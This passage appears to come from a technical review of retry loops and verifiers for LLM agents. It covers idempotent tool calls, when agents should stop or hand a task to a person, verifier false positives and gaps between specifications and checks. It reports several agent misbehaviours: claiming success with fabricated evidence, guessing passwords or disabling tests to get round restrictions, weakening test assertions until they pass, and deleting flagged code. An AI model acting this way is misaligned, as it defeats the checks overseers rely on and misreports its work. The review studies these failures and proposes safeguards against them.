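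Lessons from other tasks need even more care. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that kept a growing list of advice in its prompt. Removing the advice about failures raised its average reward on a simulated shopping site from 0.335 to 0.391. Advice to broaden a search is useful only after several empty results, and an agent that always sees such rules may keep comparing products after finding the right one.

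Sentry instead retrieves at most five lessons when it detects a matching failure, and it saves a new lesson only after checking that the agent recovered. Ji and colleagues measured the effect by copying 200 runs at the moment of intervention and continuing each run once with help and once without. The run with help scored higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and tied in the rest. The help included general repair instructions as well as lessons, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the lessons.

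### When the action may already have happened

When a request times out because no reply arrived, the action may still have taken effect. If an agent sends a payment, never receives the confirmation and retries, it pays twice. Resetting the conversation makes this more likely if the new session has no record of the first payment.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) propose a rule for such cases in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*:

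1. Send the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, accept it.
3. If the reply is missing or ambiguous, wait, then check whether the intended effect is present in full.
4. If the effect is present, report success. If it is absent, repeat the action with the same key. If the state is still unclear, wait and check again, up to the retry limit.

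The check has to cover the whole effect. For example, a check that only confirms that an invoice exists in the database would accept one with no amount.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator with injected faults. At the three fault levels, 5%, 20% and 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and other faults also became more common. The table gives percentages of 25 runs.

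| Task | Faults | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, check first | Success, blind retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| | Medium | 44 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| | High | 72 | 20 | 64 | 100 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Medium | 52 | 16 | 96 | 96 |
| | High | 76 | 20 | 96 | 100 |

Four of the six reductions in duplicates are statistically significant, as is one of the gains in success. Blind retries recorded the invoice correctly in nearly every run but often wrote it more than once, so a test that checks only the final record would miss the duplicates. The rule doesn't remove all duplicates, perhaps partly because an update can take time to appear, and a check made before then would wrongly indicate that nothing happened.

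The baseline was also weak, because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate comparison on the customer task included a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs with 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying. With so few runs the difference could be chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that the retry itself helped. An agent that can't establish what happened may do better to report the uncertainty.

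### Continuing, asking or returning nothing

Agents often keep going when they should stop. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by command-line coding agents using seven models from 2025. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. One agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, didn't notice that the command had failed, and built a whole website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23.

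The annotators also marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered. The table shows what the agents mostly did from then on.

| Behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
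| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Wrong diagnoses were the most wasteful, because each new repair looked reasonable but addressed the wrong cause. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting recovery attempts, which is sensible, but they didn't test a limit or report how often recoveries of a given length succeed. The medians don't show that 12 steps is too many, because a failed recovery continues until something stops it.

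The point after which a run can no longer recover is also much easier to identify in hindsight. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginning of a run and judged that it could no longer succeed, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of such runs.

A loop can use the number of failures and the costs to decide whether to try again, ask a person or stop. Suppose a right answer is worth £10, another attempt costs £1, and a person can supply the answer for £6. A successful attempt saves the £6, so trying again before asking pays if the chance of success is above one in six. If nobody is available, trying again pays if the chance is above one in ten.

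The chance of success usually falls with each failure, because failures suggest a harder task. If half of all tasks have a 40% chance of success per attempt and the other half are impossible, the chance for the next attempt is 20% at first, 15% after one failure, 11% after two and 7% after three. In this example, the loop should ask a person after the first failure or, if no one is available, return nothing after the third. Real tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. In Ye and colleagues' study, all five retries failed for 63 of the 181 failures and succeeded for 17.

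This calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs only £1. The case for continuing is weaker if an attempt might do damage or produce a wrong answer that passes the check, a risk that grows with the number of attempts. h1's instructions never to give up make sense when a failed proof wastes only computation and a strict checker examines every result.

In the opposite setting, nothing the agent does can succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by adding obstacles to software repair tasks, such as source files that the agent had no permission to change. It tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7.5. The agents then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit.

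The agents could already end a run and report that their work was unverified. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7%. It also reduced unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, from 3.9% of runs to 0.7%. All the unsafe requests in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. In October 2026, Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* likewise described models that mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

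Making it easier to ask for help had a small drawback. In ten runs, the agent handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. One model's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the drop was not statistically significant. When a fault may be temporary, an agent should therefore retry before asking for help.

The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, seldom used the tool. On a separate set of tasks, a simple monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence raised the model's handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. In that test, a script removed the obstacle after each accepted request, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

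A request for help is also useful only if the person can act on it. Another model judged 74% of the handover reports sufficient. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% didn't fully explain what the agent had already changed or tested.

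## How errors in the verifier limit retries

When a loop stops at the first answer that passes, its value depends on how often such an answer is right. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability $T$ (which no longer stands for temperature) and a wrong one with probability $F$. On each attempt, it accepts a right answer with probability $pT$, accepts a wrong one with probability $(1-p)F$, and otherwise rejects. A rejection leaves the next attempt with the same chances as the last. So whenever an acceptance comes, the answer is right with probability

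$$A=\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

Yu and colleagues used this formula for single steps, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. If $s = pT+(1-p)F$ is the chance that an attempt passes, a loop limited to $n$ attempts delivers a right answer with probability $A(1-(1-s)^n)$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-A)(1-(1-s)^n)$. Extra attempts raise both probabilities in the same proportion. The table uses $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.05$.

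| Chance that an attempt is right | Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 36% | 3% | 61% | 92% |
| 40% | 10 | 91.6% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.5% | 4.75% | 90.75% | 49% |
| 5% | 10 | 30% | 32% | 38% | 49% |

Answers that the verifier accepts are usually right on the easier task, but right only about half the time on the harder one. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $T/F$, which is 18 here. This raises the odds from 2 to 3 to 12 to 1 on the easier task, but from 1 to 19 to only 18 to 19 on the harder one. For accepted answers on the harder task to be right 95% of the time, $F$ would have to fall from 5% to 0.25%.

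Verifier errors compound when a pipeline checks several stages. If accepted results are right 92% of the time at each of ten stages, and no later stage repairs a mistake, all ten are right only about 43% of the time. By the bound in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires an error rate below about 0.05% among accepted results at each step, however many retries are allowed.

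### Verifiers without false positives

If $F = 0$, every accepted answer is right, however small $p$ is. On the harder task, ten attempts then deliver a right answer 37% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 99% of the time. A proof checker comes close to $F = 0$, provided the formal statement matches the intended claim.

False negatives increase the number of attempts needed and reduce the chance of success within a fixed limit. With $F = 0$, halving $T$ to 0.45 doubles the average number of attempts from 22 to 44 and cuts the success rate within ten attempts from 37% to 20%. If $F$ stays at 0.05, halving $T$ also halves $T/F$, and accuracy on the harder task drops from 49% to 32%.

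When a pipeline gets only one attempt, a verifier's false negatives can make results worse than using no verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used published runs of a coding agent on 492 real software issues, with a language model scoring each patch. Submitting the agent's only patch regardless of its score fixed 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if it scored at least 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good patches and the agent could not try again. A method that Iyengar fitted to a small labelled sample selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

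Allowing more attempts can therefore raise accuracy indirectly, by making it practical to use a stricter verifier. Suppose a higher threshold lowers $T$ from 0.9 to 0.5 and $F$ from 0.05 to 0.005. On the harder task, accuracy rises from 49% to 84%, and the average number of attempts until an acceptance rises from 11 to 34. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in general. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on how well the verifier separates right from wrong among its highest-scoring answers. If some wrong answers score as high as the best right ones, that limit is below 100%. The paper also proves that results with few attempts don't reveal the limit, since two verifiers can perform identically with few attempts but differently with more.

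### Asking the verifier again

Another way to make a noisy verifier stricter is to call it several times on the same answer and take the majority verdict. This works well if its mistakes are random. According to Iyengar, repeated calls lower the accuracy of accepted answers exactly when they increase $F$ by a larger factor than $T$.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of attempts are right. The verifier always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the other 10%, so $T$ stays at 0.9 however often it is called. Among the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to fool three calls in four, and the rest fool one call in twenty. With one call,

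$$F = 0.6\times 0.75 + 0.4\times 0.05 = 0.47,$$

and accuracy is 0.561. With many calls, the majority accepts every plausible wrong answer and rejects every other one, so $F$ rises to 0.6 and accuracy falls to 0.500. Three calls are enough to lower it to 0.541.

A rise in $F$ doesn't always lower accuracy. If each call instead accepts any right answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls accepts all of them. $T$ then rises from 0.6 to 1, and accuracy improves from 0.460 to 0.526 even though $F$ rises as before.

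Iyengar found that extra calls to real verifiers helped on one question set but hardly at all on another. Each call went to a random one of eight language models, which judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On a set of competition maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the share of questions solved by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Whether more calls are worthwhile therefore depends on how many wrong answers most of the judges accept, which developers can estimate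 from a small labelled sample.

### Unit tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full statement of this limit for language models. They used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier for model-written programs, then ran much larger test suites to find which accepted programs were wrong. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

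Programs that passed the verifier were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models can't match GPT-4o's accuracy however many times they resample.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results with a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the verifier lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning no program scored 0. They reshuffled 200 samples per task 1,000 times to see how the average score changed with the number of attempts. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the main comparison. Across their tests, the best limit was often under ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty, and it was zero when the penalty for wrong programs was high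 enough.

Later work supports the formula. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested every solver-verifier pairing of 12 models, including each model with itself, and resampled until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. The formula's predicted gain for unlimited attempts correlated with the actual gain, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family.

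Newer evidence is more favourable to weak models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to filter answers to fairly easy maths problems. The gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, mainly because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to spot. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a small model can do well with a good verifier but not with a thin test suite.

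### The tasks that stay open

The formula assumes the same $p$ for every task, but tasks differ in difficulty. On one of Iyengar's maths sets, Llama-3-8B is right 27% of the time on average but is almost never right on 44 of the 128 problems.

Easy tasks tend to leave the loop early, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard. On hard tasks, the probability $p$ that an attempt is correct is low, so an accepted output is least likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation based on Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval results. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy and that the language model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. It also assumes that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The figures below use these values.

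| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 38% |

Accuracy is 96% on an easy task and 37% on a hard one, and is the same on every attempt. Across all tasks, raising the limit from one attempt to four increases right answers from 56% to 69% and wrong answers from 11% to 24%, so the extra attempts add almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

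If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when an answer accepted on that attempt would have a probability above $c/(1+c)$ of being right. In this example, the loop should make two attempts when $c = 1$, one when $c = 4$ and none when $c = 10$. Benchmarks that count only right answers implicitly set $c$ to zero, so more attempts always look better.

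Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as verifiers and found that $T$, the rate at which a verifier accepts correct solutions, was lower on harder problems, while $F$, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, showed no clear trend. The verifiers often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. Hard tasks therefore combine a low $p$, the chance that an attempt is correct, with a lower $T/F$, which is another reason to distrust answers accepted only after many retries.

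The pattern can reverse if tasks differ mainly in how good their tests are. Suppose $p = 0.05$ and $T = 0.9$ on every task, but $F$ is zero on 90% of tasks and 0.5 on the other 10%. The average $F$ is 0.05, as before, and 49% of answers accepted on the first attempt are right. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 79% with up to ten attempts and 91% with unlimited attempts, because the badly tested tasks usually end early with a wrong answer accepted, while only right answers can be accepted on the rest. Iyengar found this unevenness in the public tests for a set of programming contests, which accepted no wrong programs on most tasks and many on a few.

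In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the share of accepted programs that were wrong still rose with the number of attempts, so differences in difficulty evidently mattered more. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why. Uneven tests might be part of the reason.

### When the verifier's error rate changes

$F$ also depends on which model writes the answers. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong answer. As a verifier of maths solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is right by about 3 for the weaker generator and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. Weaker models made more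 obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

Iyengar reports the same trend for unit tests. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time and $F$ is 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong, whereas if it is right 90% of the time and $F$ is 31%, about 3% are.

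Recalibrating the threshold can remove this effect for verifiers that give a score, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did.

$F$ can also change during a run if the loop repairs answers instead of resampling. A model that receives the verifier's reason for rejecting its last answer may then produce a wrong answer that passes. This may have happened in some of Ye and colleagues' bug-fixing retries.

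*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes a safeguard that works however the generator adapts. It requires past runs in which someone has labelled every proposal right or wrong. In each round, the method compares the verifier's latest scores with those of wrong proposals from the same round of past runs. The result is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong. A wrong proposal therefore reaches an e-value of 100 at most 1% of the time.

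The user sets a limit on the chance that the loop's first accepted answer is wrong, and the method divides that limit among the rounds. If the limit is 10% and ten rounds share it equally, each round gets 1%, and an answer needs an e-value of at least 100 to be accepted. With a hundred rounds, it would need at least 1,000. Allowing more rounds requires stronger evidence in each one, although a further step uses additional labelled runs to lower the thresholds where past results justify it.

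The guarantee limits the chance that a run returns a wrong answer, and a run that returns nothing doesn't count as wrong. The answers that pass can therefore be much less accurate than the limit suggests. A loop that accepts an answer in only 10% of runs could meet a 10% limit even if every accepted answer were wrong. The past runs must also come from the same generator and the same mix of tasks as the new run, so a team that switches to a stronger model has to label new runs.

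## Passing the check with a wrong conclusion

A loop can end with a wrong conclusion even if its verifier never makes a mistake. The verifier checks a statement, such as a formula or a list of test results, but the user wants to know whether some claim is true. The difference between the statement and the claim is the specification gap. Because of this gap, $F = 0$ in the acceptance formula guarantees a right answer only about the statement that the verifier checks.

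Suppose a proof checker is never wrong, but the pipeline misstates the problem in one attempt in ten. The prover succeeds on 5% of faithful statements and 60% of misstatements, which are easier because they leave out a condition. An attempt then proves the intended claim 4.5% of the time and some other claim 6% of the time, so 57% of accepted proofs don't support the intended claim. More retries don't change that share if each one starts with a new statement, as in the acceptance formula. When Magenta ran without its statement judge, nearly half of the proofs it accepted had wrong answers.

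A loop can pass its check with a wrong conclusion in three ways. First, the checked statement may misrepresent the question, as when the theatre pipeline swaps the prices and then correctly proves that 50 adults fit its equations. Second, the check may test an outcome when the conclusion is about a cause. If the theatre cuts its prices and sales rise, the sales figures show the rise but not the reason for it. Third, a retry may change the check itself, for example by editing the script to expect 1,260 pounds.

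### Proving the wrong statement

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LORIS, a tool that helps prove properties of C programs. Proving something about a loop usually requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. A language model proposes invariants, and Frama-C, a formal verification tool, accepts or rejects them.

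One example program sets $a$ to 0 and then adds or subtracts 1 on each of $m$ passes, which it counts with $j$. The task is to prove that $a$ ends up between $-m$ and $m$. The model proposed that $a$ always lies between $-(j-1)$ and $j-1$, and that $j$ is at least 1. Both statements are true, but they aren't enough to prove the bound because they put no upper limit on $j$.

After the rejection, LORIS prompted the model to explain in ordinary language why its invariants should work. A model then translated the explanation into logical implications, and a solver tested each one. The explanation relied on $j = m+1$ being true when the loop ends. This is true of the program, but it follows from the exit condition $j > m$ only if $j$ also has an upper limit. After receiving this error, the model added the missing limit, and the proof succeeded.

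Either the explanation or its translation could be wrong. A bad translation might make the solver reject a sound step, and the model would then revise the wrong thing. Frama-C still checks the revised invariants against the program, so a faulty diagnosis can waste attempts but can't cause a false invariant to be accepted. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs, and 47 of another 50 that involved non-linear properties.

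LORIS takes the property to be proved as input and cannot check whether it is the right one. If the programmer had asked only for $a \geq -m$, LORIS would have proved that and stopped, even if the rest of the software also relied on the upper limit.

The proof rules leave another gap. Let $P$ be what holds before the loop, $I$ the invariant, $B$ the condition for another pass, $S$ the body of the loop and $Q$ the property to be proved. The three conditions are

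$$P \Rightarrow I, \qquad \{I \land B\}\,S\,\{I\}, \qquad (I \land \neg B) \Rightarrow Q.$$

The middle condition means that a pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Together, the conditions establish $Q$ only if the loop ends. If the loop runs forever, $B$ is always true, so the last condition holds for any $Q$. Showing that the program finishes requires a separate proof.

### Tests that check too little

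Test suites usually leave a wider gap than formal properties, because they cover only the inputs that someone thought of. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured this gap for program repairs made after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Some of these updates change results without causing an error. After one update, for example, a program prints "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH".

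The team used withheld tests to decide which repairs were right, then counted how many wrong ones the visible tests would accept. In the main experiment, they ran every repair that could be made from a fixed list of code fragments. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that the researchers based on the update's release note cut this to 6.5%, and the tests rejected only 1% of the correct repairs.

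Those rates depend on which wrong repairs are included. The team added 233 harder cases, wrong repairs that matched the old behaviour on typical inputs, and about 17% of them still passed with the extra input. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. The table shows the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, counting only programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

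| Model | Typical inputs | With one extra input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are rough, but they fit the earlier evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

A coding agent's own tests can pass whether or not the bug is fixed. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a fault in the handling of regional settings and ran a test of return types. The test passed after the fix, but would also have passed before it. Running each new test on the original code exposes this problem, because a test that detects the bug should fail there.

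Agents can also pass a check by deleting the code it flags. The scorer in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) therefore has a category for removed features. It counts a run as a repair only if the defects are gone and the files that the original change added still contain code. The researchers built this scorer separately from the checker that gives agents feedback.

An agent can also do exactly what the specification requires when the specification is wrong. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports two cases in which agents rebuilt an app from a record of its behaviour. The record contained a value captured at the wrong moment, and the agents built the error into the new app. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why following a specification more closely doesn't always help.

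### Right outcome, wrong cause

Scientific agents often have to explain a result as well as produce it. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated laboratory with invented physics. Each agent receives measurements of some crystals, can change the properties of one crystal and observe the effects, and must then predict the resonance frequency of another. It also submits a graph of which properties affect which.

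On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from measurements alone. Its graphs scored only 0.471, where 1 means all the causal links and no others. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80.

The agent may have the right equation for the frequency even if its graph is poor. It can see all the other properties of the second crystal, so it needs only the ones that affect the frequency directly, whereas the graph score also counts the links among the others. A correct frequency therefore supports the prediction but is only weak evidence that the whole graph is right. Errors in the other links would matter if someone used the graph to predict the effect of changing one of those properties.

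Many failed runs ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own measurements, even though about half of the experiment budget was left. Adding a step where the agent checked its hypothesis against the collected data raised prediction accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. The test sets contain at most 50 systems of each size, so chance may account for some of this gain. The check also can't show which of two hypotheses is right when both fit the data.

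Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, separated repair from explanation more directly. They simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits, and gave each diseased organism one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

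Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but identified the fault in only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also restored all 20 and identified the fault in 7. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it. A loop that checked only for recovery would have accepted all of these treatments, along with any wrong explanations.

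The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In 53 of the study's 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. When the first observations also fitted other causes, and an experiment could distinguish at least one of them from the true cause, agents ran such an experiment in 91% of sessions. They still named the right cause in only 30% of those sessions. In one case, three experiments in a row contradicted an agent's suspicion about a gene. The agent still blamed that gene 14 experiments later, and the treatment it chose worked.

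To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the same experimental records with different amounts of help.

| Help provided with the record | Right answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes and the result that each predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| Two possible causes | 51% to 74% |
| None | 37% to 77% |

The models could find the decisive experiment when they knew what each cause predicted, but they had trouble working out the predictions. When two causes predicted nearly the same reading, most models chose the one whose prediction was closer to the actual reading instead of concluding that the experiment couldn't separate them.

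*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, a system designed to explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a neural network that carry out a task together. An agent observes each component's activity, proposes what the component does, and tests the proposal with an intervention such as disabling the component. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent receives the refuted claim as context and tries another explanation.

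The researchers tested HYVE with four models on 84 small networks whose circuits they knew. The best model on each measure chose the right type of role for 79% of components, described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits, and scored 0.59 out of 1 for describing what individual components did. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

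In HYVE, the result of an intervention is outside evidence because it comes from the network under study. But the model that proposed the explanation still designs the test and decides whether the result supports the explanation. It can therefore confirm a wrong explanation with a test that a rival would also have passed.

### Retries that weaken the check

Some loops let the model edit the tests as well as the code. *LLMLOOP* (2026) keeps the user's tests fixed, but when code fails a model-generated test, the model may change the code, the test or both. This is sometimes necessary because generated tests are often wrong, but the easiest way to get a failing test to pass may be to make it check less.

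Li, Yu and Yuan (2026), in *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, studied this problem in ChatAssert, an earlier system that completes unfinished tests. Each test already contains the actions to run, and the model writes the assertion, the line that states the expected result. The program is assumed to be correct. In one case, the model's first assertion required exactly one connection under a certain name. When that failed, the model wrote one that required more than zero, and when that failed too, one that required only that the object managing the connections existed. The last version passed, but the right fix was to correct the name and keep the count.

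The researchers planted small faults in the programs to measure how much the tests could still detect. They compared ChatAssert against a single prompt and against DCAware, their own system. The "strength" column covers only tests that passed under every method. It gives the faults detected as a percentage of those that a human-written assertion detected. The last column covers all tests and counts a failing test as detecting nothing.

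| Model | Method | Tests that passed | Strength | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single prompt | 55.0% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| | ChatAssert | 68.4% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| | DCAware | 80.8% | 93.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Single prompt | 61.4% | 91.7% | 54.6% |
| | ChatAssert | 73.2% | 86.3% | 61.6% |
| | DCAware | 88.2% | 92.8% | 78.2% |

ChatAssert's passing assertions were about five points weaker than those from a single prompt. Part of the difference may come from ChatAssert's other features, but assertions that first passed in later rounds were also weaker than those that passed immediately. Even so, repair produced enough additional working tests to detect more faults overall. A team that looked only at the pass rate would not notice the loss in strength.

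DCAware gives the model a condensed view of the relevant code and lets it query a debugger for specific values before it writes the assertion, with no repair loop afterwards. This cost $0.87 for 500 tests with GPT-5-mini, compared with $3.13 for ChatAssert. The approach suits tests meant to preserve a program's current behaviour. If the program already has a bug, the assertion may treat a buggy value as the expected result.

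A check's expected value can also change without anyone editing the check, if the check takes that value from the code under test. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found this in an air traffic simulator. One test compared the width of an aircraft's holding pattern with twice its turn radius, allowing a 6% error. A planted fault reduced the aircraft's speed and made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed.

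When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the test detected 8 more of 46 planted faults. Making the opposite change to a sound test lost 4 of 19. These measurements come from one system and one author, but the same problem can arise whenever a loop repairs code and its test uses that code to calculate the expected result, because each repair can change both the actual and expected results.

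Freezing every generated test would cause a different problem, because some tests wrongly reject correct solutions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written test suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct solutions. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution reduced this to 5% or less. Replacing wrong expected values with the results of a correct program could also salvage suites, but letting the model that wrote the tests repair them didn't solve the problem. An ordinary loop seldom has a correct program to compare with, since producing one is often its purpose.

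### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the specification while the loop runs. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes a loop that can't change its own specification or verification tools, and people must approve any later changes to the tools. The loop also pauses for human input if the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds. This is a design rather than a measured result. The software around the model should also run the check and record the verdict itself, since command-line agents sometimes fabricate evidence of success.

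*AuXSpec* (2026), which turns program specifications into formal ones, shows that repair can still work under such limits. A judge reviews any claim that a test case is wrong, and if it agrees, the system brings in a held-back test case, at most once per problem. Repair raised the share of hard problems that passed from 22.1% to 95.7%. But only 3.1% of recorded repair rounds dealt with failed test cases, so these results are weak evidence of how many wrong acceptances the rule prevents.

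There is better data on checks hidden from the generator. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, which added stricter tests to a benchmark of 500 software issues. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. But the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the issues, because those tests required details of the reference solution. A hidden test can therefore reject good work too, and the generator can't read the test to find out why. Hiding the test also stops being useful if the loop reports the result after every attempt and retries until an attempt passes.

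Who writes the check also matters. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three extra inputs per task from the release note and the visible requirements, without seeing any repair. With these inputs, the tests accepted 7.0% of wrong repairs, close to the 6.5% accepted with the researchers' own extra input. Inputs written by the repairing models helped less, and none of those gains was statistically significant. However, models did no worse with their own tests than with another model's, so the test writer's capability may matter more than whether it also wrote the repair.

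Writing the tests before the code seems safer. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise, because they inherited the code's mistakes.

A separate judge can look for weakened or mistaken statements. Magenta's statement judge has the clearest measured benefit, because no accepted proof had a wrong answer when the pipeline used it. For tests, *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare repaired tests with the versions developers wrote. A person checked 382 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 375.

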